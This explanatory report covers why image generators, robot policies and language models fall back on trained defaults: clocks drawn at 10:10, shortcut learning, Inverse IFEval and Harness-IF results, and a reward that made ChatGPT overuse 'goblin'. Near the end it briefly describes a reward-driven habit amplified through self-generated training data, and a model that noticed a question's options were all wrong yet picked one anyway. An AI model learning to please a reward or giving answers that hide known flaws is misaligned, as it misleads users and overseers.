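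Güzelant and colleagues report the distribution of displayed times separately. The most common time was 10:10 for all four models in their summary: Stable Diffusion 3.5 (34% of readable clocks), Flux.1 (26%), Flux.2 (48%) and Gemini Nano Banana (47%). Because the prompts had asked for various times, these are residual default rates. Without a matching test in which the prompt gives no time, we cannot tell how far the request moved each model. The 48% for Flux.2, for example, could be a fall from 90% or no change at all.

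The figures also leave out unreadable clocks, so they can't be compared directly with Cazzaniga's 25%. In a small sample from four older models, people could read the time on only 33% to 80% of the clocks, depending on the model.

### What individual models reveal

Combining a model's default with its results under different prompts can narrow down the cause of a failure. These are the Magnific results for five of the current models:

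| Model | Dials at 10:10 with no time | Fully correct images with digits | Fully correct images with drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Krea 2 | 21 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Seedream 5 Pro combined a strong default with full compliance on Higgsfield too. It put 46 of 54 dials at 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, and drew all 18 images correctly when the prompt gave the time in digits. A weak default does not guarantee compliance. Four current models put 10 or fewer of their 27 dials at 10:10. Of these, GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst made no mistakes with digits, while Ideogram 4.5 and Recraft V4.1 never got a whole image right.

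Flux.2 Max kept drawing clocks at 10:10 whether the prompt gave no time, gave the time in digits or described the hands. It produced three fully correct images when given the drawing, so it can draw the requested times at least occasionally. There is less doubt that MAI Image 2.5 can draw them, but neither model's pictures show whether it processed the written times.

Ideogram 4.5 rarely drew 10:10 and seems to have a different problem. On Higgsfield, it went from 0 of 18 correct images with digits to 17 of 18 with the drawing. It can draw the hands in the right positions but apparently can't convert "2:35" into those positions. Cazzaniga chose 10:10 as the default in advance and grouped everything else as "other time", so the classification would miss any other time Ideogram might favour.

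The six images with the requested time written on the dial came from the pilot run, in which Cazzaniga gave all 52 models the times in digits, using an earlier version of the prompt. In one of them, Seedream 4 4K put the right time in a small window on each dial (2:35, 6:50 and 11:20) but set the hands on all three clocks to 10:10. The main study also suggests that models seldom mix up the clocks, since only 4 of 540 dials showed a time meant for a neighbouring clock.

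Cazzaniga proposes that the models have a weak link between a described position and its geometry, and a strong prior on the pose of the clock hands. This fits the date windows, but only six pilot images showed the pattern. As Cazzaniga notes, the experiment can't exclude other explanations, such as how models handle a long list of constraints.

### Showing the model the answer

Someone who just needs a picture of a watch at 2:35 is better off attaching a simple drawing than rewording the request. With a drawing, MAI Image 2.5 and Seedream 5 Lite each went from no correct images to nine out of nine, and Luma Uni-1.1 went from none to eight. The method doesn't work for every model. Nano Banana 2 drew six of nine images correctly on Magnific with or without the drawing, and Nano Banana Pro drew only one of nine correctly with it.

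The model also has less to do when it is given a drawing, because the user has already worked out the answer. Users can easily do this for a clock, but those who can't sketch or find the arrangement they want can't use this remedy.

The angles in the drawing may not have caused the whole improvement. Some models also copied the drawing's plain style, producing flatter, simpler dials that may have been easier to draw and to read. Cazzaniga proposes three follow-up tests: a drawing of a dial without hands, a reference in the style of a photograph, and a drawing combined with digits. If the drawing without hands also improved the results, the simpler style would explain part of the improvement.

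Developers can also give the model a better encoding of angles. Güzelant and colleagues encode the angle θ of each hand as a pair of numbers, (sin θ, cos θ), so that 359° and 1° have nearly identical codes even though 359 and 1 are far apart. A small network converts each pair into a special token, and the two tokens replace the written time in the prompt. With these tokens and some further training, Stable Diffusion 2.1 placed both hands within 6° of the target in 63% to 78% of images, depending on which automatic reader scored them.

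When the researchers fine-tuned the same model in the ordinary way, with the time given only as text, accuracy stayed below 1%. Their training images covered nearly every minute on the dial and contained fewer clocks near 10:10 than the average for other times. At least for this older model and this amount of training, the model needed a usable link between the requested time and the angles of the hands as well as balanced examples.

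### How reliable are the readings?

Until recently, AI models were poor at reading clocks, which matters for an experiment that relies on them to do so. ClockBench, a test of 180 clock faces, appeared in September 2025. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the best model then read 13.3% of the clocks correctly, compared with 89.1% for people, and that the best score a year later was 66.7%.

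The readers may also share the bias that the experiment measures. For *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), the FlagEval team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence tested vision-language models on measuring instruments and deliberately excluded photographs of clocks at 10:10. GPT-5 still answered "10:10" for 20% of the real clock photographs, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did so for 73%. Two readers with this bias could agree on a wrong time, so 96% agreement doesn't establish that 96% of the readings are right. Cazzaniga acknowledges this and reports that no person has yet checked a random sample of the dials on which both readers agreed.

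The bias seems to have been small in this case. The readers were newer models, and they reported the positions of the hands instead of naming a time. They also found the requested time, without being told it, on all 81 dials that GPT 2.5 Flare, GPT 2.5 Sunburst and Seedream 5 Pro drew from digits on Magnific. Readers that tended to read clocks as 10:10 would have misread some of these dials. But all 81 were well drawn, and distorted clocks might be more likely to make a reader default to 10:10.

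The choice of reader can change a score. Güzelant and colleagues scored the same images from their improved model with three automatic readers. Accuracy was 72% with GPT-5.6, 63% with Claude Opus 5 and 78% with ItsAboutTime, a program built to read clocks. People who read a smaller sample put it at 75%.

### What the clocks leave open

Three target times are too few to show how the models handle times in general. Round times such as 3:00 might be easier, and times close to 10:10 might be harder to tell from the default. All the prompts were in English. The test on Magnific used nine images per model and prompt, so small differences between models mean little. The word "identical" in the prompts might also have encouraged some models to draw the same hands on all three clocks. That could explain why the clocks in an image matched, but not why they so often showed 10:10.

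The origin of the habit is also uncertain. Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, describe internet clock pictures as heavily biased towards times such as 10:10, but they support this with examples from an image search, not a count. Cazzaniga calls it plausible that the habit comes from training data but did not test this.

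The best indirect evidence comes from a model that reads clocks. The FlagEval team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on synthetic pictures of instruments in which every clock time was equally likely. The share of real clock photographs it read as "10:10" fell from 24% to 3%. Changing the mix of times in training can apparently weaken the habit, but the model also got better at reading instruments in general, which could account for part of the drop. A direct test for image generators would be to count the times shown in their training pictures, then train otherwise identical models on different mixes.

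### A recipe for other defaults

The same approach can test a default in any generative model:

1. **Run a control without the instruction.** Keep the rest of the prompt the same, generate many outputs and record which result is most common. This avoids assuming a default that the model doesn't have.
2. **Write matched requests.** In a prior-conflicting case, such as a request for 2:35, the default and the correct response differ. In a prior-consistent case, such as a request for 10:10, they agree. Cazzaniga used only conflicting cases. Adding consistent ones would show how much of a model's apparent accuracy comes from its default.
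3. **Classify the errors.** Fix the categories in advance, count how many errors return to the default, and work out how many would do so by chance. If software does the sorting, have people check a random sample, including cases where the automatic readers agree.
4. **Compare outputs in pairs.** Match results from the same model and scene with and without the instruction, then again with an aid such as a drawing. The first comparison measures how far the instruction moves the model, and the second tests whether the model can produce the alternative at all.

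## Shortcut learning: why a model can learn to ignore an instruction

A network that can reduce its training error without using one of its inputs may never learn to use that input, and an ordinary test may not reveal the gap. Researchers call this shortcut learning. It may explain why three of the current models in Cazzaniga's test drew every dial at 10:10 even when the prompt gave other times. Using the caption to place the hands may hardly ever have helped during training.

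### Stars, moons and X-rays

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the idea with a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The researchers sort the rules that a network could learn into four levels, each a subset of the one before:

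1. All possible rules, including useless ones. "Answer 'star' if there is a white pixel" fails even in training, because moons contain white pixels too.
2. Rules that fit the training pictures. Some of these fail on new pictures of the same kind, which is known as overfitting.
3. Rules that also work on new pictures of the same kind. A network could go by shape, by location or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller.
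4. The intended rule, which here is to go by shape. It still works when a star turns up at the top left.

A shortcut is a rule that reaches the third level but not the fourth. It works on the training data and on similar tests but fails where the intended rule would still work. The network in this example learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when location no longer predicted the answer. The training pictures contained no information showing that shape was the intended cue.

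Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, it could predict pneumonia reasonably well from the hospital alone.

Ordinary tests miss such shortcuts because developers usually shuffle the data and set part of it aside for testing, so any accidental pattern in the training data also appears in the test. A test scan from a hospital in the training data still shows that hospital's token. To expose the shortcut, a test has to break the pattern, for instance by using scans from other hospitals. Collecting more data in the same way seldom helps, since a larger dataset usually has the same biases.

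Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks learn shortcuts because shortcuts are easier to learn than the intended rule. The usual training method favours simple functions, and a common loss function provides little further training signal once a classifier has found a simple rule that works. Language models have the same weakness. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, an older model, whether one sentence followed from another. Its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3% when they added an irrelevant true statement such as "and green is not red".

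### What a generator can leave out

A classifier can ignore most of a picture, as long as what remains separates the categories. An image generator has to produce the whole watch, including the strap, the numerals and the reflections in the glass, but it can still ignore some or all of the prompt. The shortcut is to predict the output from everything except the instruction. An image generator can rely on how watches usually look, and a robot policy on what its camera shows. Language models similarly tend to favor frequent answers, and *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies that trace this tendency to the pretraining data.

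The less an instruction adds to what a model could have guessed without it, the less the model loses by ignoring it. In the invented example below, that loss is small.

### A thousand photographs of watches

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 photographs of watches. In 970 of them the time is 10:10, and the other 30 each show a different time. The captions describe the strap, the table and the light. Only one caption states the time, for a watch that shows 2:35.

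Consider only how well a model predicts the time shown. For each photograph the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct time. A model that ignores captions does best by matching the frequencies, with 0.97 for 10:10 and 0.001 for each of the other times. Its total penalty is

−970 ln 0.97 − 30 ln 0.001 = 29.55 + 207.23 = 236.78

A model that uses captions perfectly has no penalty on the watch whose caption states the time. It still has to guess the time on the other 999, so its total penalty is 228.9. Using the captions therefore reduces the penalty for the time by 7.9, or about 3%. The reduction is an even smaller share of the whole training loss, which also covers the strap, the table and everything else in the picture.

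Now add 30 photographs, each at a new time that its caption states.

| Training set | Penalty if the model ignores captions | Penalty if it uses them | Cost of ignoring them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 photographs, one caption with the time | 236.8 | 228.9 | 7.9 |
| The same, plus 30 varied photographs with the time in the caption | 474.5 | 228.9 | 245.6 |

The training set has grown by only 3%, but the training penalty for ignoring the captions is now 31 times as large. Watches at 10:10 still make up 94% of the photographs, so a model that uses the captions will still draw 10:10 when the prompt doesn't name a time. A model can learn both a strong default and how to follow prompts from the same training set, which fits Seedream 5 Pro's results in the clock experiment.

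The new photographs need to show different times. If all 30 were captioned "2:35", the model could learn that one case and still fail at 6:50. Thirty different times make a general rule about the angles of the hands more useful, although a large network might memorise all 30.

Testing on randomly chosen photographs would barely distinguish the two models trained on the original set. If the developer held back 100 of the 1,000 photographs at random, there would be a 90% chance that none of their captions stated the time, in which case the two models would score almost the same.

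The example is simplified. Diffusion models minimise a squared error rather than −ln p, but a caption that omits the time can't help them place the hands either. The calculation also shows only that training rewards a model for using the caption, not that the model can do so. Stable Diffusion 2.1 still failed after Güzelant and colleagues fine-tuned it on clocks with the times given as text.

### Deleting a colour from the captions

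Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, ran a small experiment close to this example. They trained a diffusion model on tiny pictures of red circles, blue circles and red triangles, then asked it for a blue triangle, which it had never seen. With complete labels, the model drew one correctly. The researchers then removed the word "red" from a growing share of the red triangles' labels without changing the pictures. As that share rose, the model responded to the same request with purple triangles and eventually red ones.

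Only the labels changed, so the pictures can't have caused the difference. With the colour missing from the labels, the model learned to connect the word "triangle" with red, and putting "blue" in the prompt no longer overrode that link. Park and colleagues compare this to strawberries, which captions rarely describe as red. They show that a leading image generator of the time drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one.

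When half the labels omitted the colour, an ordinary prompt still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 training steps. When the researchers made the colour signal in the prompt stronger than normal, the model reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps. It could already draw blue triangles, but a prompt of normal strength didn't reliably produce them. The experiment used 32 by 32 pixel pictures and only a few concepts, so it shows that leaving words out of labels can have this effect, but not how large the effect is in a commercial generator.

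### Horses riding astronauts

Image generators from a few years ago could draw an astronaut riding a horse but struggled with a horse riding an astronaut. A natural explanation is that models tend to draw the arrangement that is more common in their training data, even when prompted for the rarer one. *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2023) tested this by counting relations in the captions used to train Stable Diffusion 2.1. Software searched about 1.3 billion captions for a subject, verb and object, and found all three in about a tenth. The researchers then generated one picture for each of 769 relations, and five people rated how well each picture matched its prompt on a scale from 0 to 1.

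The model's outputs were rated higher when the requested relation was more common in the captions. Among relations whose reverse never appeared in the captions, ratings rose by 0.31 with each tenfold increase in the number of examples. Of the 26 relations with more than 100 examples, 18 had an average rating above 0.75, the researchers' threshold for success.

The effect of a common reverse was less clear:

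| Requested relation | Change in rating for each tenfold increase in the reverse relation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Absent from the captions | −0.06 | 0.38 |
| Present, but rarer than its reverse | −0.11 | 0.11 |
| More common than its reverse | −0.40 | below 0.01 |

The prompt "a horse riding an astronaut" belongs in one of the upper two rows, where the effect is small and could be due to chance. Lovering and Pavlick say in the body of the paper that they found no strong evidence that this prompt fails because its reverse is common, although the abstract gives a stronger impression. For relations absent from the captions, the subject's usual role was a better predictor. A ball is often chased but seldom chases anything, so "a ball chasing a dog" puts the ball in an unfamiliar role.

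This was an observational study of a single model, and the ratings don't record what the failed pictures showed. A low-scoring picture could show an astronaut on a horse, which would be a return to the default, or a horse with no astronaut. Newer models may also behave differently. In a later note on the project's web page, Lovering writes that reinforcement learning has apparently helped with such problems, but expects the underlying issues to persist in a milder form.

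### Pictures that break ordinary rules

Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, tested newer generators on the CF-World benchmark. The title refers to Bertrand Russell's story of a turkey that expects food whenever the farmer arrives, until it is killed for Thanksgiving. The benchmark has 1,092 scenarios from physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology, each with three prompts. The Level 1 prompt describes a scene under ordinary rules. Level 2 changes a rule and describes the visible result. Level 3 changes the rule without describing the result, so the model has to work it out. For gravity, the three prompts might describe a dropped apple, an apple that rises because gravity points upwards, and a dropped apple in a world where gravity points upwards.

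Two vision-language models scored every picture from 0 to 1 on a list of questions. These are some of the results with Qwen3-VL as the judge:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Prior Resistance Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
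| FLUX.2-dev | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| BAGEL | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

All 14 models in the study did worse at level 2 than at level 1, and worse again at level 3. The drop from level 1 to level 2 matters most for overrides, because level 2 prompts describe what the picture should show. Scores from Gemini-3-Pro, the other judge, were higher for the strongest models (0.76 for Nano Banana Pro at level 2) but followed the same overall pattern.

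Part of the drop between levels comes from the scoring. If a model scored below 0.5 on the ordinary scene, Lei and colleagues set its scores for the altered versions to zero. They also gave the judges different instructions at different levels. They told Qwen3-VL to be balanced about ordinary scenes and to look for flaws in altered ones, because in early trials it had given high marks to some altered scenes that looked normal. Comparisons between models at the same level are therefore more reliable than the size of the drop between levels.

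The last column is the Prior Resistance Rate, which Lei and colleagues calculate as

PRR = (mean level 2 score) / √(mean level 1 score)

The rate is presented only as an auxiliary summary, and it is a poor measure of resistance to a prior. If model A scores 0.40 at both levels and model B falls from 0.90 to 0.60, both have a rate of 0.63, even though changing the rule lowered only B's score. The formula also doesn't account for what the wrong pictures showed. An apple that falls as usual and an unrecognisable apple could lower the rate equally, though only the falling apple is a return to the default. A residual default rate would separate the two cases.

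Lei and colleagues suggest that stronger knowledge of the ordinary world may make altered scenes harder for a model to generate. They point to Qwen-Image, which beat FLUX.2-dev at level 1 but lost to it at level 2, and this result held over five repeated runs. However, the models that did best at level 1 also did best at level 2, so this pair is weak evidence for a general rule.

Three further tests on the ten models with public weights help narrow down the cause. One used 113 pairs of concepts that rarely occur together, each matched with a common pair. The models scored 0.92 to 0.99 on the common pairs and 0.80 to 0.90 on the rare ones, so they could usually draw an unfamiliar combination but did somewhat worse than on a common one.

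Another test replaced the key nouns in the level 2 prompts with descriptions, to avoid words that might call up a standard picture. All ten models improved, with gains ranging from 0.01 for Janus-Pro-7B to 0.09 for FLUX.2-dev. Familiar nouns could have been leading the models to draw things as they usually look, but a description can also make a request clearer. Because the gains were small, Lei and colleagues conclude that such word associations are not the main cause of failure at level 2.

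The remaining test applied rules to simple symbols, which removed most of the drawing difficulty. The models did poorly even under ordinary rules, scoring from 0.19 to 0.61. Under altered rules they scored from 0.07 to 0.53, and Qwen-Image scored 0.40 on both. Lei and colleagues therefore see reasoning about rules as the main bottleneck. This explains level 3 better than level 2, where the prompt already describes the result.

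### Robots that repeat the trained task

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make a formal version of the argument about captions for robots in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*. They point out that a recorded demonstration contains many camera frames but only one instruction, and that the instruction can often be guessed from the scene. If a drawer is in view, the task probably involves opening or closing it.

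Let v be the camera image, ℓ the instruction and a the robot's action, and let H stand for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The information that the instruction adds about the action, once the image is known, can take two equivalent forms:

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a)

Entropy in this setting is never negative, so the right-hand form cannot exceed H(ℓ | v), the uncertainty about the instruction for someone who sees only the image. If that uncertainty is at most a small number ε, then

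best loss without the instruction ≤ best loss with the instruction + ε

In the watch example, the captions were of little use because they left out the time. A robot's instruction does describe the action, but the model can already predict the action from the image. In both cases, a model can ignore the words and still do almost as well in training.

Xu and colleagues conclude that training will produce a policy that relies on vision alone. *LangForce* (2026) uses the same bound, and *APT* (2026) adds that training is biased towards the vision-only policy because it is simpler. The bound itself shows only that ignoring the instruction adds little to the training loss, so experiments are needed to find out whether real policies ignore it.

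In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested policies without instructions after the policies had been fine-tuned on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. One policy, OpenVLA-OFT, still completed 69.1% of its tasks, compared with 97.1% when it had the instruction. But in one group of LIBERO tasks, the scene stays the same and the robot has to identify the task mainly from the instruction. On that group, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.9% to 10.0% without the instruction. The model had apparently learned to use language where the training data made language necessary.

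The researchers then built LIBERO-CF, which keeps LIBERO's scene layouts but gives the robot a different, feasible task. It has 50 tasks in four groups:

- 15 in which the target used to be a background object
- 10 with a different target object
- 10 longer tasks with new targets
- 15 with objects that the policy never saw in fine-tuning.

Each policy attempted each task 50 times. Fang and colleagues recorded whether it completed the requested task and whether it completed the original training task instead.

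| Policy | LIBERO, with instruction | LIBERO, no instruction | LIBERO-CF, requested task | LIBERO-CF, trained task instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The last column approximates a residual default rate. A fourth policy, X-VLA, completed the requested task in 13.8% of trials and the trained one in 39.3%. All these policies would get excellent or near-excellent scores on the standard LIBERO test, where the instruction matches the scene.

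The habit also appeared on a physical robot arm. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups, and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. When they asked for the left cup, the robot picked up the middle one in 8 of 10 trials. In another set-up, the robot had learned to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When asked to move only the apple, it often added the banana.

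A few more demonstrations made a large difference. The researchers varied the number of demonstrations for four of the less familiar tasks and ran 10 trials per task at each number. The robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations, 8 with one per task, and 22 with two. This resembles the effect of the extra captioned watches, although demonstrations also give the robot practice at the movement. *CAST* (2025) describes a way to produce such variety without recording every alternative by hand. A vision-language model proposes other instructions for a moment in an existing recording, and a separate policy generates the matching actions.

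### Shortcut or missing skill?

The main objection to this account is that a model may fail at an unusual request simply because it can't combine the parts or produce the result. A generator that has never learned to draw a ball as the pursuer would get "a ball chasing a dog" wrong even without a shortcut. The CF-World results support this objection, because the models struggled even with ordinary rules. So do the findings of Lovering and Pavlick, in which inexperience with a word's role predicted failure better than the frequency of the reverse relation did.

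The robot results are harder to explain in this way. LIBERO-CF also records whether the gripper touched the requested object, which takes less skill than finishing the task. OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in only 4.7% of trials and the object from its training task in 83.6%. If the robot were following the instruction but lacked the skill to finish the task, it should have touched the requested object more often.

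Fang and colleagues also removed the trained object from the scenes in one group of tasks without changing the instructions. Average success across the three policies rose from 20% to 40%, and for π0.5 it rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The robots therefore already had some of the necessary skill, and the trained object's presence had kept them from using it. Removing an object also leaves fewer wrong objects to grab, which may account for part of the gain. Since 60% of attempts still failed, lack of skill remains a large part of the problem.

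For image generators, the experiment by Park and colleagues gives the clearest answer, because a stronger colour signal produced the blue triangle that an ordinary prompt had missed. The same kind of network combined colour and shape correctly when its labels were complete but not when they left out a word. Incomplete captions can therefore cause poor composition, which suggests that a shortcut and weak composition can both explain the same failure. Neither CF-World nor the study by Lovering and Pavlick includes a comparable experiment with captions, so they don't show how often this happens in full-sized generators. The clock experiment offers indirect support, since some models succeeded only when given a drawing.

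A model can also ignore an instruction only partly. Fang and colleagues mapped where π0.5 tried to grasp across 50 trials. With no instruction, most attempts centred on the trained object. With a new instruction, attempts spread over both the trained object and the requested one. The instruction affected the robot's movements, but often not enough to change which object it picked up.

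## Defaults taught by fine-tuning and by rewards

Some strong defaults come from post-training, the stages meant to make a model follow instructions. The example answers used in fine-tuning are usually correct, well spelled and neatly laid out, and hardly any contain a misspelling the user wanted. Rewards can strengthen the same defaults, because a reward that favours tidy answers or attractive pictures may still favour them when the user has asked for something else.

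### Reversing the conventions of fine-tuning

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) built the *Inverse IFEval* test from these conventions. They listed the habits they had seen in fine-tuning data and reversed each one to get eight types of instruction. Experts wrote the first questions, language models generated more of the same kind, and people reviewed the results. The test has 1,012 items, half in Chinese and half in English. Its name refers to IFEval, an older test of ordinary instructions that software can check.

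The table gives English scores for OpenAI's o3-high, the best model in the study, and for the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-235B. Only the Thinking version writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Type | What the model should do | o3-high | Qwen3-235B Thinking | Qwen3-235B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | Point out that none of the offered answers is right | 56.7 | 5.9 | 34.8 |
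| Intentional textual flaws | Include a set number of misspellings | 88.4 | 56.6 | 35.7 |
| Code without comments | Write working code with no comments | 82.9 | 79.7 | 85.4 |
| Counter-conventional formatting | Give ten pieces of advice without a list or paragraph breaks | 68.4 | 57.9 | 21.7 |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | Answer ten easy questions, only five of them correctly | 78.9 | 58.4 | 21.9 |
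| Instructional induction | Answer a simple question that resembles a standard problem | 70.6 | 40.3 | 46.8 |
| Mid-turn modification | Follow only the last of several changing requests | 84.6 | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| Counterfactual answering | Answer from a supplied text that contains a false statement | 82.1 | 68.5 | 51.9 |
| All items | | 75.7 | 54.2 | 40.3 |

Language models scored the answers. The first judge matched scores verified by human experts 88% of the time. Zhang and colleagues raised agreement to 98% by choosing the best judge for each type of item and rewriting the judges' instructions.

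Models that followed ordinary instructions well did not always follow instructions that conflicted with their training. Among the 15 models compared on both tests, Qwen3-235B Instruct ranked 5th on IFEval and 15th on Inverse IFEval.

Few people need an answer with exactly six misspellings, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the test items don't have to be useful. They compare them to the puzzles in an IQ test, which can measure a general ability even though nobody meets them in daily life. In their view, users will always make some requests that post-training didn't cover. The comparison holds only if the scores predict how models handle unusual requests that people really make, and they didn't test that. Some of the items do have practical uses. For example, a teacher might want a passage with planted errors.

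### Are these failures overrides?

The models could usually produce the right answer. When Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each item and kept the best, four of the five models they tested this way scored close to 90 or higher.

The scores don't separate returns to a default from other mistakes, though, and the published examples include both. Doubao 1.6 Thinking was told to get only one of five easy questions right and answered all five correctly, which looks like an override. Claude Opus 4 was told to put one, two and three misspellings in three sentences in a row. It put four in the third, so it departed from normal spelling but miscounted. GPT-OSS-120B, told to avoid "bullet point format", wrote a numbered list, which arguably follows the wording of the request.

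Question correction fits the definition least well. A typical item is a multiple-choice question with no correct option. A model that picks an option anyway is following a habit, but the prompt contains no explicit instruction to reject the options.

### When thinking helps

Thinking models generally did better. Qwen3-235B Thinking beat the Instruct version by 14 points in English and by 27 in Chinese (70.6 to 43.3). Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to a preference for common instructions, learned in fine-tuning, and suggest that thinking gives a model a chance to reflect on what it learned. The two Qwen versions may differ in other ways, but a Doubao model also did better with thinking switched on than with it off.

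The exception is question correction, where the Thinking versions of Qwen3-235B and the smaller Qwen3-30B scored far below their Instruct versions in both languages. An answer from Claude Opus 4 shows how this can happen. The model had to find the weight of an empty cup that weighs 150 grams when full of water and 100 grams after someone pours out two thirds of the water. It worked out the correct answer, 75 grams, noted that this was not among the options (25, 35, 45 and 55), and chose 45 as a reasonable middle value.

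The model found the flaw while reasoning but still gave an answer in the usual form. One possible cause, which Zhang and colleagues did not test, is reinforcement learning on problems that always have a correct answer, since this training never rewards a model for rejecting the question.

Newer models have improved only a little. The best score in the original study was about 76. *Seed2.0*, from ByteDance Seed, the lab behind the benchmark, gives scores of 80.9 for Gemini 3 Flash, 79.6 for Gemini 3 Pro and 78.9 for the lab's own Seed2.0 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 72.4 and GPT-5.2 scored 72.3, slightly below GPT-5-high's 2025 score. The same table gives GPT-5.2 a score of 97.5 on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, so its weaker result on this benchmark is unlikely to reflect a general lack of ability.

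### Measuring the default first

Inverse IFEval assumes that all models share certain defaults. *ReFormBench* (2026) instead takes each model's unconstrained answer to a question as its default, then requests a different format. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, applied a similar idea to coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code and run commands over many steps. They point out that an agent that obeys a rule may have done the same thing without it.

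To find the defaults, the researchers ran nine models on tasks without the rules. They labelled each rule by whether it opposed what the models did by default, and used their own judgement where the runs gave no evidence. They then gave 12 models 60 coding tasks, three times each, with 25 to 35 rules per task.

All 12 models did worse on the rules that opposed a default. Their overall compliance ranged from 72.1% to 85.9%, and their compliance with those rules from 66.1% to 78.6%. The average gap was 5.8 percentage points, but this understates the difference, because the overall figure includes the rules that opposed a default. Those rules made up about 52% of the verdicts, so

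overall rate − rate on opposing rules = 0.48 × (rate on all other rules − rate on opposing rules)

and a gap of 5.8 points on the left means that models followed the other rules about 12 points more often. Rules that oppose a default may also be harder in other respects, which would account for some of this.

Huang and colleagues do not say which stage of training produced the defaults. Inverse IFEval does not establish the stage either, because it did not compare models before and after fine-tuning. A model could learn to comment its code in pretraining, for example, since programmers comment theirs. Zhang, Lei and colleagues named supervised fine-tuning as the cause in an earlier abstract, but in the conference version of the paper (2026) they blame "alignment training" in general.

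### A reward that favoured goblins

OpenAI could trace the goblins in ChatGPT's metaphors to a particular reward because it had its own training records. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits and found that its use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

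The words became even more common with GPT-5.4. The Nerdy personality, which had its own system prompt, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Its responses used the word about 78 times as often as ChatGPT's other responses did.

The system prompt called for playful language, which could explain some of this. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

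This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as creature words became more common under that prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. The same parameters produce answers with and without the prompt, so a habit learned in one setting can carry over to the other.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Developers sometimes use a model's own outputs as examples for later fine-tuning, so a model can learn to imitate phrases that earned an earlier one high rewards. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become habitual, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

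A simplified calculation shows how this loop could turn a slight preference into a strong default. With the usual penalty, weighted by β, for straying from a reference model, and an extra reward d for answers that contain a goblin but are otherwise equal, the exact solution is

new odds of a goblin = old odds × e^(d/β)

Suppose that 1% of answers contain a goblin, d is 0.2 and β is 0.1. The odds rise by a factor of e², or 7.4, so 6.9% of answers contain one after training. If developers train the next model to imitate these answers and apply the same reward again, the share rises to 36%. The numbers are invented, and real training stops short of the exact solution, but the example shows why a habit can grow from one model to the next even if the reward stays the same.

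### The ban in Codex

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and employees noticed the goblins when they tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI therefore added a ban to the instructions that Codex gives the model. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reproduces the ban, which lists six creatures and extends to all other animals, except where one is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

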